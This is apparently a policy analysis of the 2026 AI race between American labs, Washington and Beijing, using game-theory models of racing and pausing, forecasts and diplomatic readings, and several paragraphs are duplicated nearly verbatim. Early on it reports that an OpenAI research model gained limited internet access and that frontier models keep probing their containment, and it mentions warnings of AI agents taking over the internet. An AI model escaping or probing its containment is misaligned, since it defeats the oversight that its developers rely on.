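The Commerce Department's testing centre was meanwhile reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Closer contact could get a worrying test result to the president's advisers within hours. It could also let them discourage a finding that embarrasses a favoured company or contradicts what Trump has said about robots, and outsiders would see the same arrangement either way.

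### What the labs could see

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models keep searching for holes in the containment. If staff order a halt, a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds.

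OpenAI paused without asking anyone's permission, which supports Sacks in one respect. But 11 days is about 3 per cent of a year, a short delay for a company that was repairing its own security. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI feared losing control of a model it already had, but weaker evidence that it expected a takeoff. OpenAI kept selling products, and on 29 September, with training still halted, Altman presented new tools meant to make AI more persistent and independent. He also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

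The best outside evidence on the speed of AI progress came from METR, which Anthropic had allowed to examine internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research, and judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

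A doubling would be consistent with the early part of a fast takeoff, but it doesn't show that one has begun. Ten years of progress at the old rate would take five years if the speed doubled once and stayed there, or two and a half if it doubled at the start of each year. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the speed is still rising, and METR measured it at only one time. AI also learns well-specified tasks most easily, so progress on messier work may be slower.

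Anthropic's redactions keep readers from checking much of this. The company said publishing the evidence could help other developers speed up. Withholding it is a sensible precaution if the methods accelerate research, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests.

On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company either observes a sufficient speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what current models had done. Companies can be sued over misleading statements in such filings, which makes this one more reliable than an essay. But they also have a legal reason to disclose every risk they can think of, and an expectation is much harder to prove false than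 a measurement.

### Amodei's second essay

Amodei had earlier asked the labs to coordinate, but by late November he was outlining a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by then, and Amodei credited the Accord with encouraging similar steps elsewhere. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

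On 2 December, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for the speed limit because a slowdown helps only if labs learn to control their models in the extra time.

The limit is also the proposal that most directly reflects a belief in fast takeoff. An official who expects AI to spread gradually through hospitals and factories would have no reason to support it. Enforcing it would require someone to measure how much AI was speeding up each lab's research, as METR had just tried to do, and Congress to decide who could see the evidence that Anthropic had blacked out.

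Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced about $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The companies' total is about 360 times the Pentagon's 2024 request, though the years differ and the Pentagon is only one government buyer.

Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year on cloud computing and AI. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Public money in China is also scattered. CSIS reports that about 80 per cent of the competition for government support in Chinese industry takes place at the local level. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which it would have to do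 to build AGI itself.

Governments affect the pace most through chip policy. Washington lets Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for a quarter of the revenue but blocks sales of its newer chips, and Beijing limits H200 imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. Both policies slow China's frontier labs but have little effect on the pace of American labs.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race needs a finish line, which is why people don't speak of a GDP race. By that standard, a government that only wants AI in every factory isn't racing to AGI, even if it talks about winning. Labs drive the American frontier race by all three tests. In China, the state drives a campaign to adopt AI, while labs drive a smaller effort at the frontier, which the state could end.

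## Who drives the race when firms expect a faster takeoff than states

In September 2026 the American labs asked to slow down and the White House told them to keep going, although the labs expected far more of AI than the government did. Who could end such a race depends on who is driving it. In lab-driven racing, firms' expectations and capital set the pace, and the state permits or assists. In state-driven racing, a government's goals, money or orders set the pace, and firms are its instruments. Three questions help to tell them apart:

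| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pace? | Labs decide when to train and release models, though officials interrupted one release and limited another in June 2026 | Labs set the pace of research, while the State Council sets dated targets for adoption |
| Who pays? | Almost entirely private companies and their investors | Private companies, on a much smaller scale, with help from local governments |
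| Who could stop it? | Each lab can stop itself, but no official has tried to halt a training run | The Party could halt any lab, but has shown no wish to |

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced about $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The companies' total is about 360 times the Pentagon's 2024 request, though the years differ and the Pentagon is only one buyer.

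Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year on cloud computing and AI. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Public money in China is also scattered. CSIS reports that about 80 per cent of the competition for government support in Chinese industry takes place at the local level. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which it would have to do to build AGI itself.

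Governments affect the pace most through chip policy. Washington withholds Nvidia's newest chips from China, and Beijing limits imports of the H200. Both policies slow China's frontier labs but have little effect on the pace of American labs.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. By that standard, a government that only wants industry to adopt AI widely isn't racing to AGI, even if it talks about winning. Labs drive the American frontier race on all three questions. China has a state-driven campaign to adopt AI and a smaller, lab-driven frontier effort that the state could end.

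### How belief turns into spending

A simple contest shows how beliefs about takeoff can set the pace. Two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100 if a fast takeoff comes and 10 if it does not. If they believe the chance of a fast takeoff is q, they expect the prize to be worth:

100q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 90q

Suppose each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, which economists call a Tullock contest. A rival that spends x while the other spends y can expect to gain:

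(expected prize) × x ÷ (x + y) − x

One more unit of spending raises the chance of winning by y ÷ (x + y)². A rival gains by spending more until this increase, multiplied by the expected prize, falls to 1. Equal rivals spend the same amount, so y = x and the increase becomes 1 ÷ (4x). Setting (expected prize) ÷ (4x) equal to 1 shows that each rival spends a quarter of the expected prize.

If both rivals hold q = 0.5, the expected prize is 55 and each spends 13.75. If both hold q = 0.05, the expected prize is 14.5 and each spends about 3.6. Two believers therefore spend nearly four times as much as two sceptics on the same technology.

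If a believer at 50 per cent faces a sceptic at 5 per cent, and each knows what the other expects, the believer spends 9.1 and the sceptic 2.4. The believer spends a third less than it would against another believer, because an opponent who spends little is easier to beat. If Chinese labs and officials do expect a slower takeoff, an American lab has more reason to spend against its American rivals than against China. Total spending also rises with the number of believers, from 27.5 for two to 44 for five.

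But the average American giant spends about nine times as much a year as Alibaba, and belief alone cannot explain that difference. In a contest between two rivals, spending is proportional to the expected prize, so if the companies differed only in belief, the American one would have to be about 90 per cent sure of a fast takeoff and Alibaba would have to give it no chance. Eddie Wu's speeches make that hard to believe. The American companies also have cheaper capital, more customers and better access to chips, which must account for much of the difference.

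The contest also assumes that the people who hold the beliefs have the money. A lab head who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 50 per cent, but whose investors put it at 5 per cent, can spend only what those investors will provide. Investors' expectations therefore matter as much as lab heads' expectations, and so do the forecasts lab heads use to change investors' minds.

### When slowing down pays

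The calculation changes when it includes the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that in a fast takeoff, racing carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe and slowing carries 10 per cent. A catastrophe is a loss of 200, twice the value of the takeoff prize. But slowing gives a foreign rival 30 per cent of the prize that the country would otherwise have won.

Slowing reduces the expected loss by q × (0.4 − 0.1) × 200, or 60q. It costs 0.3 × (10 + 90q), or 27q + 3. It therefore pays when:

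60q > 27q + 3

Slowing down is worthwhile when q, the probability of a takeoff, is above 3 ÷ 33, or about 9 per cent. For a lab head who puts q at 50 per cent, slowing avoids 30 of expected harm and gives up 16.5, so it makes sense to ask for it. For an official who puts q at 5 per cent, slowing avoids 3 and gives up 4.35, so it makes sense to refuse. The two agree about the danger of a takeoff and the value of the prize, and disagree only about how likely a takeoff is.

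The result depends heavily on the numbers:

| Change to one assumption | Slowing pays when q is above | Official at 5% | Lab head at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | Refuses | Asks |
| The foreign rival gains 15% of the prize | 3% | Agrees | Asks |
| The foreign rival gains 50% | 33% | Refuses | Asks |
| A catastrophe costs 400 | 3% | Agrees | Asks |
| A catastrophe costs 100 | Never | Refuses | Prefers to race |
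| Slowing cuts the danger only to 30% | Never | Refuses | Prefers to race |
| A takeoff is worth 200 | Never | Refuses | Prefers to race |

Slowing is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in a takeoff is greater than the part of the takeoff prize it gives up. The starting values are 60 and 30. Halving the first or doubling the second leaves even someone certain of a takeoff with no reason to slow down. People who believe in a decisive advantage and think the labs can control their models are roughly in this position. An official who put the chance of a takeoff at 50 per cent and thought slowing would reduce the danger by only ten percentage points would also refuse. Washington's refusal in September therefore does not prove that it disbelieved in takeoff.

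The foreign rival might also cause the catastrophe itself. Suppose that after an American slowdown, China has a 30 per cent chance of reaching takeoff first, and races if it does. The slowdown then reduces the danger from 40 per cent to 19 per cent instead of 10, and the threshold rises from 9 to 20 per cent. A verified agreement with China would reduce both this danger and the share of the prize that America gives up.

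Published models of a race between states give similar results. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries tend to accelerate when the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and allows one country to be ahead. It finds that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. In one case it describes, the leader would rather pause, but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

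Both models treat each country as a single player. Abraham and colleagues also assume that countries direct their firms' choices and that everybody has the same view of the benefits and risks. These assumptions make the mathematics manageable, but they presuppose a state-driven race and leave out the gap between firms' and states' beliefs. In America in 2026, firms and their government disagreed about whether to accelerate.

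### Why a lab might race alone but want a joint slowdown

David Sacks told the labs that they could slow down without anybody's permission. A lab might still have good reason to keep racing until the others agree to stop. Take two equal American labs, both at q = 0.5, whose leaders count the whole loss of 200 as their own. The danger depends on the faster lab. If both slow, they share the 70 per cent of the prize that stays in the country. If only one slows, the other wins 80 per cent of the full prize. If both race, each expects half of 55 minus an expected loss of 40, or −12.5. Leaving out spending, lab A's payoffs are:

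| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 9.25 | −29 |
| Lab A races | 4 | −12.5 |

If lab B races, lab A should race too, because slowing would give up most of the prize without making anyone safer. If B slows, A should also slow. Both labs are much better off if they slow together, but A should slow only if it is at least 76 per cent sure that B will too. A lab that is less sure can therefore race while sincerely asking for a joint slowdown.

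The labs face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race whatever the other did, even though both would be better off if both held back. The labs' situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma if their leaders count only half of the harm, a loss of 100. Racing alone is then worth 24 to a lab and slowing together is worth 14.25, so each lab would cheat on an agreement to slow down unless somebody could punish it.

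The same disagreement appears in the debate about states. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states face a trust dilemma if they care most about survival and superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, because a race would risk war and loss of control. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, also disputes the common argument that everyone would like to stop but nobody can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country might be right to race if its rival were certain to race. But they consider such certainty implausible, and think a country's own behaviour affects what its rival does.

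Two lab heads have described their position much as the table does. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and models two firms that can each stop permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain level of technology. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster occurs.

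Trust matters as well as speed of detection. If each firm thinks the other is too likely to be reckless, both race to disaster. At a moderate level of trust, they might either stop at once or race to the end. At this level, faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop.

Fudenberg and Koh also wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which they finished less than two weeks after Amodei's September essay. In this model, firms can change speed and resume work after stopping. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises when the most capable AI model gets ahead of it. When the danger is low, only racing can be sustained. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can be, and at high levels, pacing can still be sustained but constant racing cannot. When firms pace, the leader goes a certain distance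 beyond what is safe and then waits, while the firm behind it keeps racing to catch up. Because the leader gives up its lead in a slowdown, a firm in second place has a selfish reason to support one.

Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the others respond. This is a good argument for putting evaluators inside the labs, since the government's voluntary review would catch the cheating late.

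*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recommends two remedies that would change the payoffs directly. Making developers liable for unsafe AI raises the cost of racing, and sharing the winner's prize lowers the reward. In the two-lab example, liability could make leaders count the full 200 and turn a prisoner's dilemma back into a trust dilemma. If a prize-sharing rule then cut a lone racer's share from 80 to 60 per cent, a lab would need to be only about 25 per cent sure that its rival would slow before slowing itself, instead of 76 per cent.

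### An older model of cutting corners

Much of this work follows *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams that can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, when the team does not care who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

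The formulas give these chances of disaster when skill varies between 0 and 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

More teams and more hostility both make the race more dangerous here. A lab that tells its staff and its government that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe increases hostility, and so gives everyone who believes the claim a reason to accept more risk.

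In the 2013 model, information can increase the danger because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. The teams in the model choose their precautions only once, whereas firms that can watch each other and respond can use information to enforce restraint. Publishing how close the labs are could therefore do harm if they have no agreement to slow down, but it could help make such an agreement work.

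### Firms, states or investors

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that the race to AGI is among American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. They pointed out in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not think AGI was imminent and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the AI Action Plan and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

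These sources are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind much of Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues cite him for the claim that the story of the race is mostly American. But the spending figures support his view, as does the fact that those who expect a fast takeoff compete hardest with each other.

Opponents of a slowdown sometimes overstate the evidence from China. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against a ban on superintelligence by citing Eddie Wu's road map and investments of more than $53 billion. Alibaba had announced that sum for cloud computing and AI seven months before Wu's speech. The sum is also less than a tenth of what four American companies announced for 2026 alone.

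However, competition with China is also a real concern for US labs, not just an excuse. OpenAI brought forward some of its releases after DeepSeek released R1, so a Chinese lab did affect the pace of the race. When Amodei asked Washington for a slowdown, he still warned about authoritarian states getting ahead, which made his request harder to grant. That is hard to explain if he used China only to win favours for his company.

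Others think governments drive the race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes an escalation in which American technology controls provoke Chinese retaliation and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, perhaps over Taiwan. The US government is also a customer of the industry. Palantir, a data-analysis company, won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion while urging the military to spend more on AI.

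Export controls have held back Chinese labs and explain much of the rivalry between the two states, but they do not explain why American labs move so fast. The four American companies planned to spend more than $10 billion on AI in an average week of 2026. Washington has also competed inconsistently. Its decision to resume H20 sales to China angered security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

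CSIS puts more weight on capital markets. American investors value companies such as OpenAI highly despite their limited revenue, which lets the companies keep building. China tends to subsidise whole industries, so many firms compete and profits fall. Total profits in its electric vehicle industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. On 2 January 2026, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla alone. Companies with low valuations cannot raise as much money based on a forecast.

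Capital markets explain the scale of the American race well, but investors are unlikely to have led the labs to request a slowdown that might reduce the labs' value. Investors also get much of their view of AI from the lab heads. The labs seem to choose the goal and the pace, while the government mostly lets them continue and investors limit how much they can spend. A sharp fall in share prices could therefore slow the race more than any policy the US government has tried.

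### Whether Washington might take over

Governments can take over the race from firms. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop on this possibility. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy assumed that someone in the United States had built, by the end of 2035, an AI that made research on algorithms ten times as fast. They then estimated the chance that a government-led project had built it. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model.

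Their average estimate was 34 per cent. The experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28, and the average 90 per cent interval ran from 11 to 61 per cent. They divided the 34 per cent as follows:

| Form of government project | Chance |
|---|---|
| A consortium of several labs | 14% |
| A contract with one private lab | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalising a company partway through | 4% |
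| Legally compelling a company to build the model | 3% |

The organisers also showed participants 35 earlier American technologies. The government had led 78 per cent of the megaprojects but only 23 per cent of the past advances in AI. Weighting each group of technologies equally would imply a 59 per cent chance of a government project. Most participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing this.

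Fear of China was the main reason they gave for expecting a government project. They also gave reasons to doubt it, namely a preference for private enterprise, a shortage of skilled staff and the cost. Four of the 11 thought that if such an AI arrived within a few years, the government would be too slow to build it first. One added that officials might not notice the milestone, since faster research on algorithms attracts less attention than a new weapon. A fast takeoff would therefore make a government project less likely, unless a shock persuaded Washington to act in time. A government that expects a slow takeoff is also the least likely to have prepared for a fast one.

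Eleven people with such wide intervals can't settle the question, and they met before the government's interventions of 2026. Those interventions showed that officials would restrict a model they thought dangerous, but not that they wanted to build one. The workshop also defined government leadership strictly. A president who received daily reports on a training run and could order it to stop would not be leading a project unless the government also acquired the model. The 34 per cent is therefore the estimated chance of a project that meets this definition, and the chance that Washington will be able to stop a training run could be considerably higher.

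## How Washington and Beijing read each other's intentions

Participants in the workshop on a possible government AI project gave fear of China as the main reason to expect one. That fear depends on what Americans think China is trying to do, and Chinese sources suggest different aims. Eddie Wu of Alibaba describes a path to self-improving superintelligence, while the State Council counts smart devices and AI agents. American sources differ too. Dario Amodei expects AI to build its own successors, but Tanner and colleagues report that the White House official who addressed the United Nations' AI meeting in July 2026 emphasised adoption and economic growth. Analysts in both countries have to judge whose statements best predict what the other country will do.

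### Four ways to read a divided country

| Reading | What the analyst concludes | The mistake it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the lab | The country is racing to superintelligence and a decisive advantage | Starting a crash programme, or even a war, over a plan that no government has adopted |
| Believe the state | The country wants industry, exports and jobs | Missing a takeoff that a lab achieves while its government is thinking about something else |
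| Treat the difference as deception | The state is hiding an AGI effort behind dull plans, or using a lab to say what it cannot | Rejecting a sincere offer because every denial looks like part of the plan |
| Treat both as noise | Only chips, money and weapons count | Ignoring a real warning, or preparing for the worst that the rival could possibly do |

The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that officials tend to see a rival as more centralised and coordinated than it is. They know about the quarrels and accidents inside their own government but see only the results of a rival's decisions, which therefore look planned. They also tend to assume that a rival who hurts them meant to. Both habits make officials more likely to suspect deception, because a lab and a ministry that simply disagree can look from abroad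 as if they are following one plan.

Jervis also contrasted two explanations of how conflicts grow. In the spiral model, both states mainly want security, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression and responds with more precautions of its own. In the deterrence model, one state is aggressive and sees restraint as weakness. Concessions help in a spiral but make things worse with an aggressor, so a government that picks the wrong model makes itself less safe.

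*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a 1978 article by Robert Jervis, argues that the risk of conflict is greatest when attack is easier than defence and states can't tell whether a rival is preparing to attack or to defend itself. A fast takeoff might meet both conditions. If a short lead could be decisive, each side would have reason to move first, and the same data centre could serve a lab that wants time for safety research or a government that wants to disarm its rival.

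An analyst can trust different sources on different questions. Labs know more than officials about how fast their models are improving, while officials know more about what their government will fund, permit or forbid. Much of the confusion in September 2026 came from treating a lab head's words as evidence about government policy.

### Amodei's September essay, as Beijing read it

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked for a slowdown and wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also asked Washington to keep blocking sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. He wrote that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world".

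Amodei sees the two requests as consistent because he thinks a country needs a lead before it can risk slowing down. To a reader in Beijing, he seemed to be proposing that America slow down while ahead and keep China from using the time to catch up.

Chinese officials replied on 14 September (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* had already published an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions meant to contain China. The commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ..." (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

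*Global Times* also asked three Chinese researchers for their views. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's models. Liu Shaoshan, who leads work on AI-controlled robots at an institute in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

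Stan observes that the ministry responded to one executive's blog post as if the White House had written it. This is the error that Jervis describes, and it was especially clear here because Donald Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown the day before. But the ministry had some grounds for its reading. On chips, Amodei was asking Washington to tighten a policy it already had. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, a complaint Anthropic had also been making. A Chinese official who saw both make the same accusation within a week could reasonably suspect coordination.

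Xiao's remark resembles David Sacks's charge that Amodei wanted rules that would hurt his competitors. Critics in both Washington and Beijing thus attributed the essay to Anthropic's commercial interests. The Chinese replies that ABC News and Stan quote treat the essay as part of a trade dispute and deal almost entirely with what Amodei wanted to do to China. None takes up his most urgent warning, that a swarm of AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet.

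Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty to ABC News by asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States wants China's help while restricting its computing power. One possibility is that China gets more chips in return for limits that both sides can verify. Amodei's proposals rule this out because he believes America's lead depends on chips.

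### Whether a lab can promise restraint that its government rejects

*The Logic of Images in International Relations* (Jervis, 1970) distinguishes signals, which honest and dishonest actors can send equally easily, from indices, which observers trust because they are hard to fake. Amodei's essay was a signal. A report by outside evaluators on how much computing power Anthropic was using for training would be closer to an index.

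Trump's refusal made Amodei's sincerity easier to believe, since he was clearly not speaking for the White House. It also made an American slowdown less likely, and that matters more to Beijing than what one executive thinks. Suppose four American labs promise to slow down. Beijing gives each lab an 80 per cent chance of keeping its promise, and gives the government a 50 per cent chance of letting the slowdown continue. If these chances are independent, the chance that the slowdown lasts is:

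0.8⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 20 per cent

The figure would rise to only 26 per cent if one lab proved beyond doubt that it would keep its promise, but to 41 per cent if the government credibly endorsed the slowdown. Real labs watch each other and would probably stop or race together, so their chances of keeping the promise are not independent. But under any plausible assumptions, the government could still undo the slowdown.

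A lab might try to convince Beijing by letting Chinese experts inspect its work. The lab would probably need official permission, because in June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use two of Anthropic's models. Beijing could see slower public releases without an inspection, but a lab can stop releasing models and keep building better ones for its own research.

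A lab can therefore give believable evidence about itself, especially if it makes a sacrifice that outsiders can verify, but it cannot credibly promise that the United States will follow a policy the president opposes.

### What the two presidents agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and planned to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

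The May summit produced no finished agreement on AI safety, but the two governments were discussing a protocol. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lee attributes much of the momentum for these talks to Anthropic's Mythos model. Chinese officials first suspected that Mythos was American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. They then began to worry that American firms could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics exposed. This fear gave Beijing a practical reason to talk, and a government can have it without expecting a takeoff.

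Outsiders disagreed about what Beijing wanted from the May meeting. An AI governance centre at Fudan University (2026) wrote that long-term prospects for cooperation on AI remained promising. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's talk of "strategic stability" as an attempt to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. Both could be right, since a government that wants to delay new controls may also want fewer dangerous accidents.

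US and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of the trade talks that preceded Xi's visit to Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold another round by November, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

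The two sides then described the agreement differently. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both countries had agreed to use Trump's new term. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers only to "artificial intelligence". The American version alone is therefore not good evidence that Beijing now expected superintelligence.

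Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would require an alert. That same week, on 20 September, OpenAI paused its most advanced training because a research model had gained limited internet access. The published terms do not settle whether Washington would have to report such an event, and it could do so only if the lab told officials first. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

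Trump was much less willing to go beyond a warning system. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that a week after the summit he turned down calls to work with China on AI safety. Yet on 10 November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Chinese officials therefore had to work out which of the two men spoke for the American government.

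In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His position is compatible with Xi's if he objects to shared limits but accepts shared warnings. An official who expects no takeoff can still want a hotline, because an AI agent's accidental break-in to a foreign power grid could look like a deliberate attack.

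At the same meeting, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026)). His remarks were closer than Trump's to the American labs' worries. But they are weak evidence that he expects a takeoff, because China is behind and would gain if the United States slowed down, and because he offered no limit on Chinese labs.

### How Americans read China

The most detailed reading of China by an American lab is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which the company published on 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing. Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028 and describes two versions of that year:

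| | Washington tightens its policy | Washington leaves the gaps open |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in model capability | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| China's position | Gets the equivalent of America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030 | Puts nearly equal models to use faster and sells them cheaply abroad |
| Talks on AI safety | More likely to succeed, because America has leverage | Harder, because both sides feel pressure to release models quickly |

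To reach the first version, Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese use of foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad.

Anthropic accepts that the AI+ Initiative is about spreading AI through the economy and the state, and does not claim that China has a secret AGI project. It considers this spread dangerous in itself, because the Chinese government could use whatever its labs built for surveillance, cyberattacks and war. The argument is robust because it doesn't depend on whether Xi believes in takeoff. For the same reason, China could say little to reassure someone who accepts it, since only evidence that China was falling behind would be reassuring.

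The company also describes Chinese labs as under the Party's "jurisdiction and control". The Party could take charge of them, but DeepSeek chose AGI as its goal and paid for the work itself. An analyst who takes the Party's power to direct labs as proof that it does so will see every ambitious Chinese lab as part of a state-driven race.

Anthropic suspects Chinese officials of deception about the chip controls. The officials and state media call the controls futile, while Chinese executives say a shortage of computing power holds them back. Anthropic believes the executives and thinks the officials are trying to influence American policy. It is probably right, since Chinese lab heads had made the same complaint to Chinese audiences for years. But Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, because it wants the controls to continue.

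Other Americans suspect that China's adoption plans conceal a drive for AGI. The Jamestown Foundation gives this view some support by arguing that AGI has become central to Beijing's strategy. But Beijing could want AGI eventually without running a crash programme to build it, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke see no sign of one.

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chips supports the view that China's leaders are not secretly racing to AGI. By May, Washington had approved sales to Chinese AI companies, but Beijing was holding up the deal, as the researcher Aidan Powers-Riggs notes in DigiChina's forum. Lee describes a dispute between "security hawks", who distrust American chips, and "development boosters", who want the computing power. Leaders racing to AGI would have had a strong reason to side with the boosters at once.

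Where Chinese labs train their models is also evidence of what Beijing expects from AI. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. If Beijing expected those models to decide the balance of power, it would be taking a great risk by leaving them in countries that Washington can pressure. But it might keep a separate military project at home, and commercial labs' behaviour would reveal little about that.

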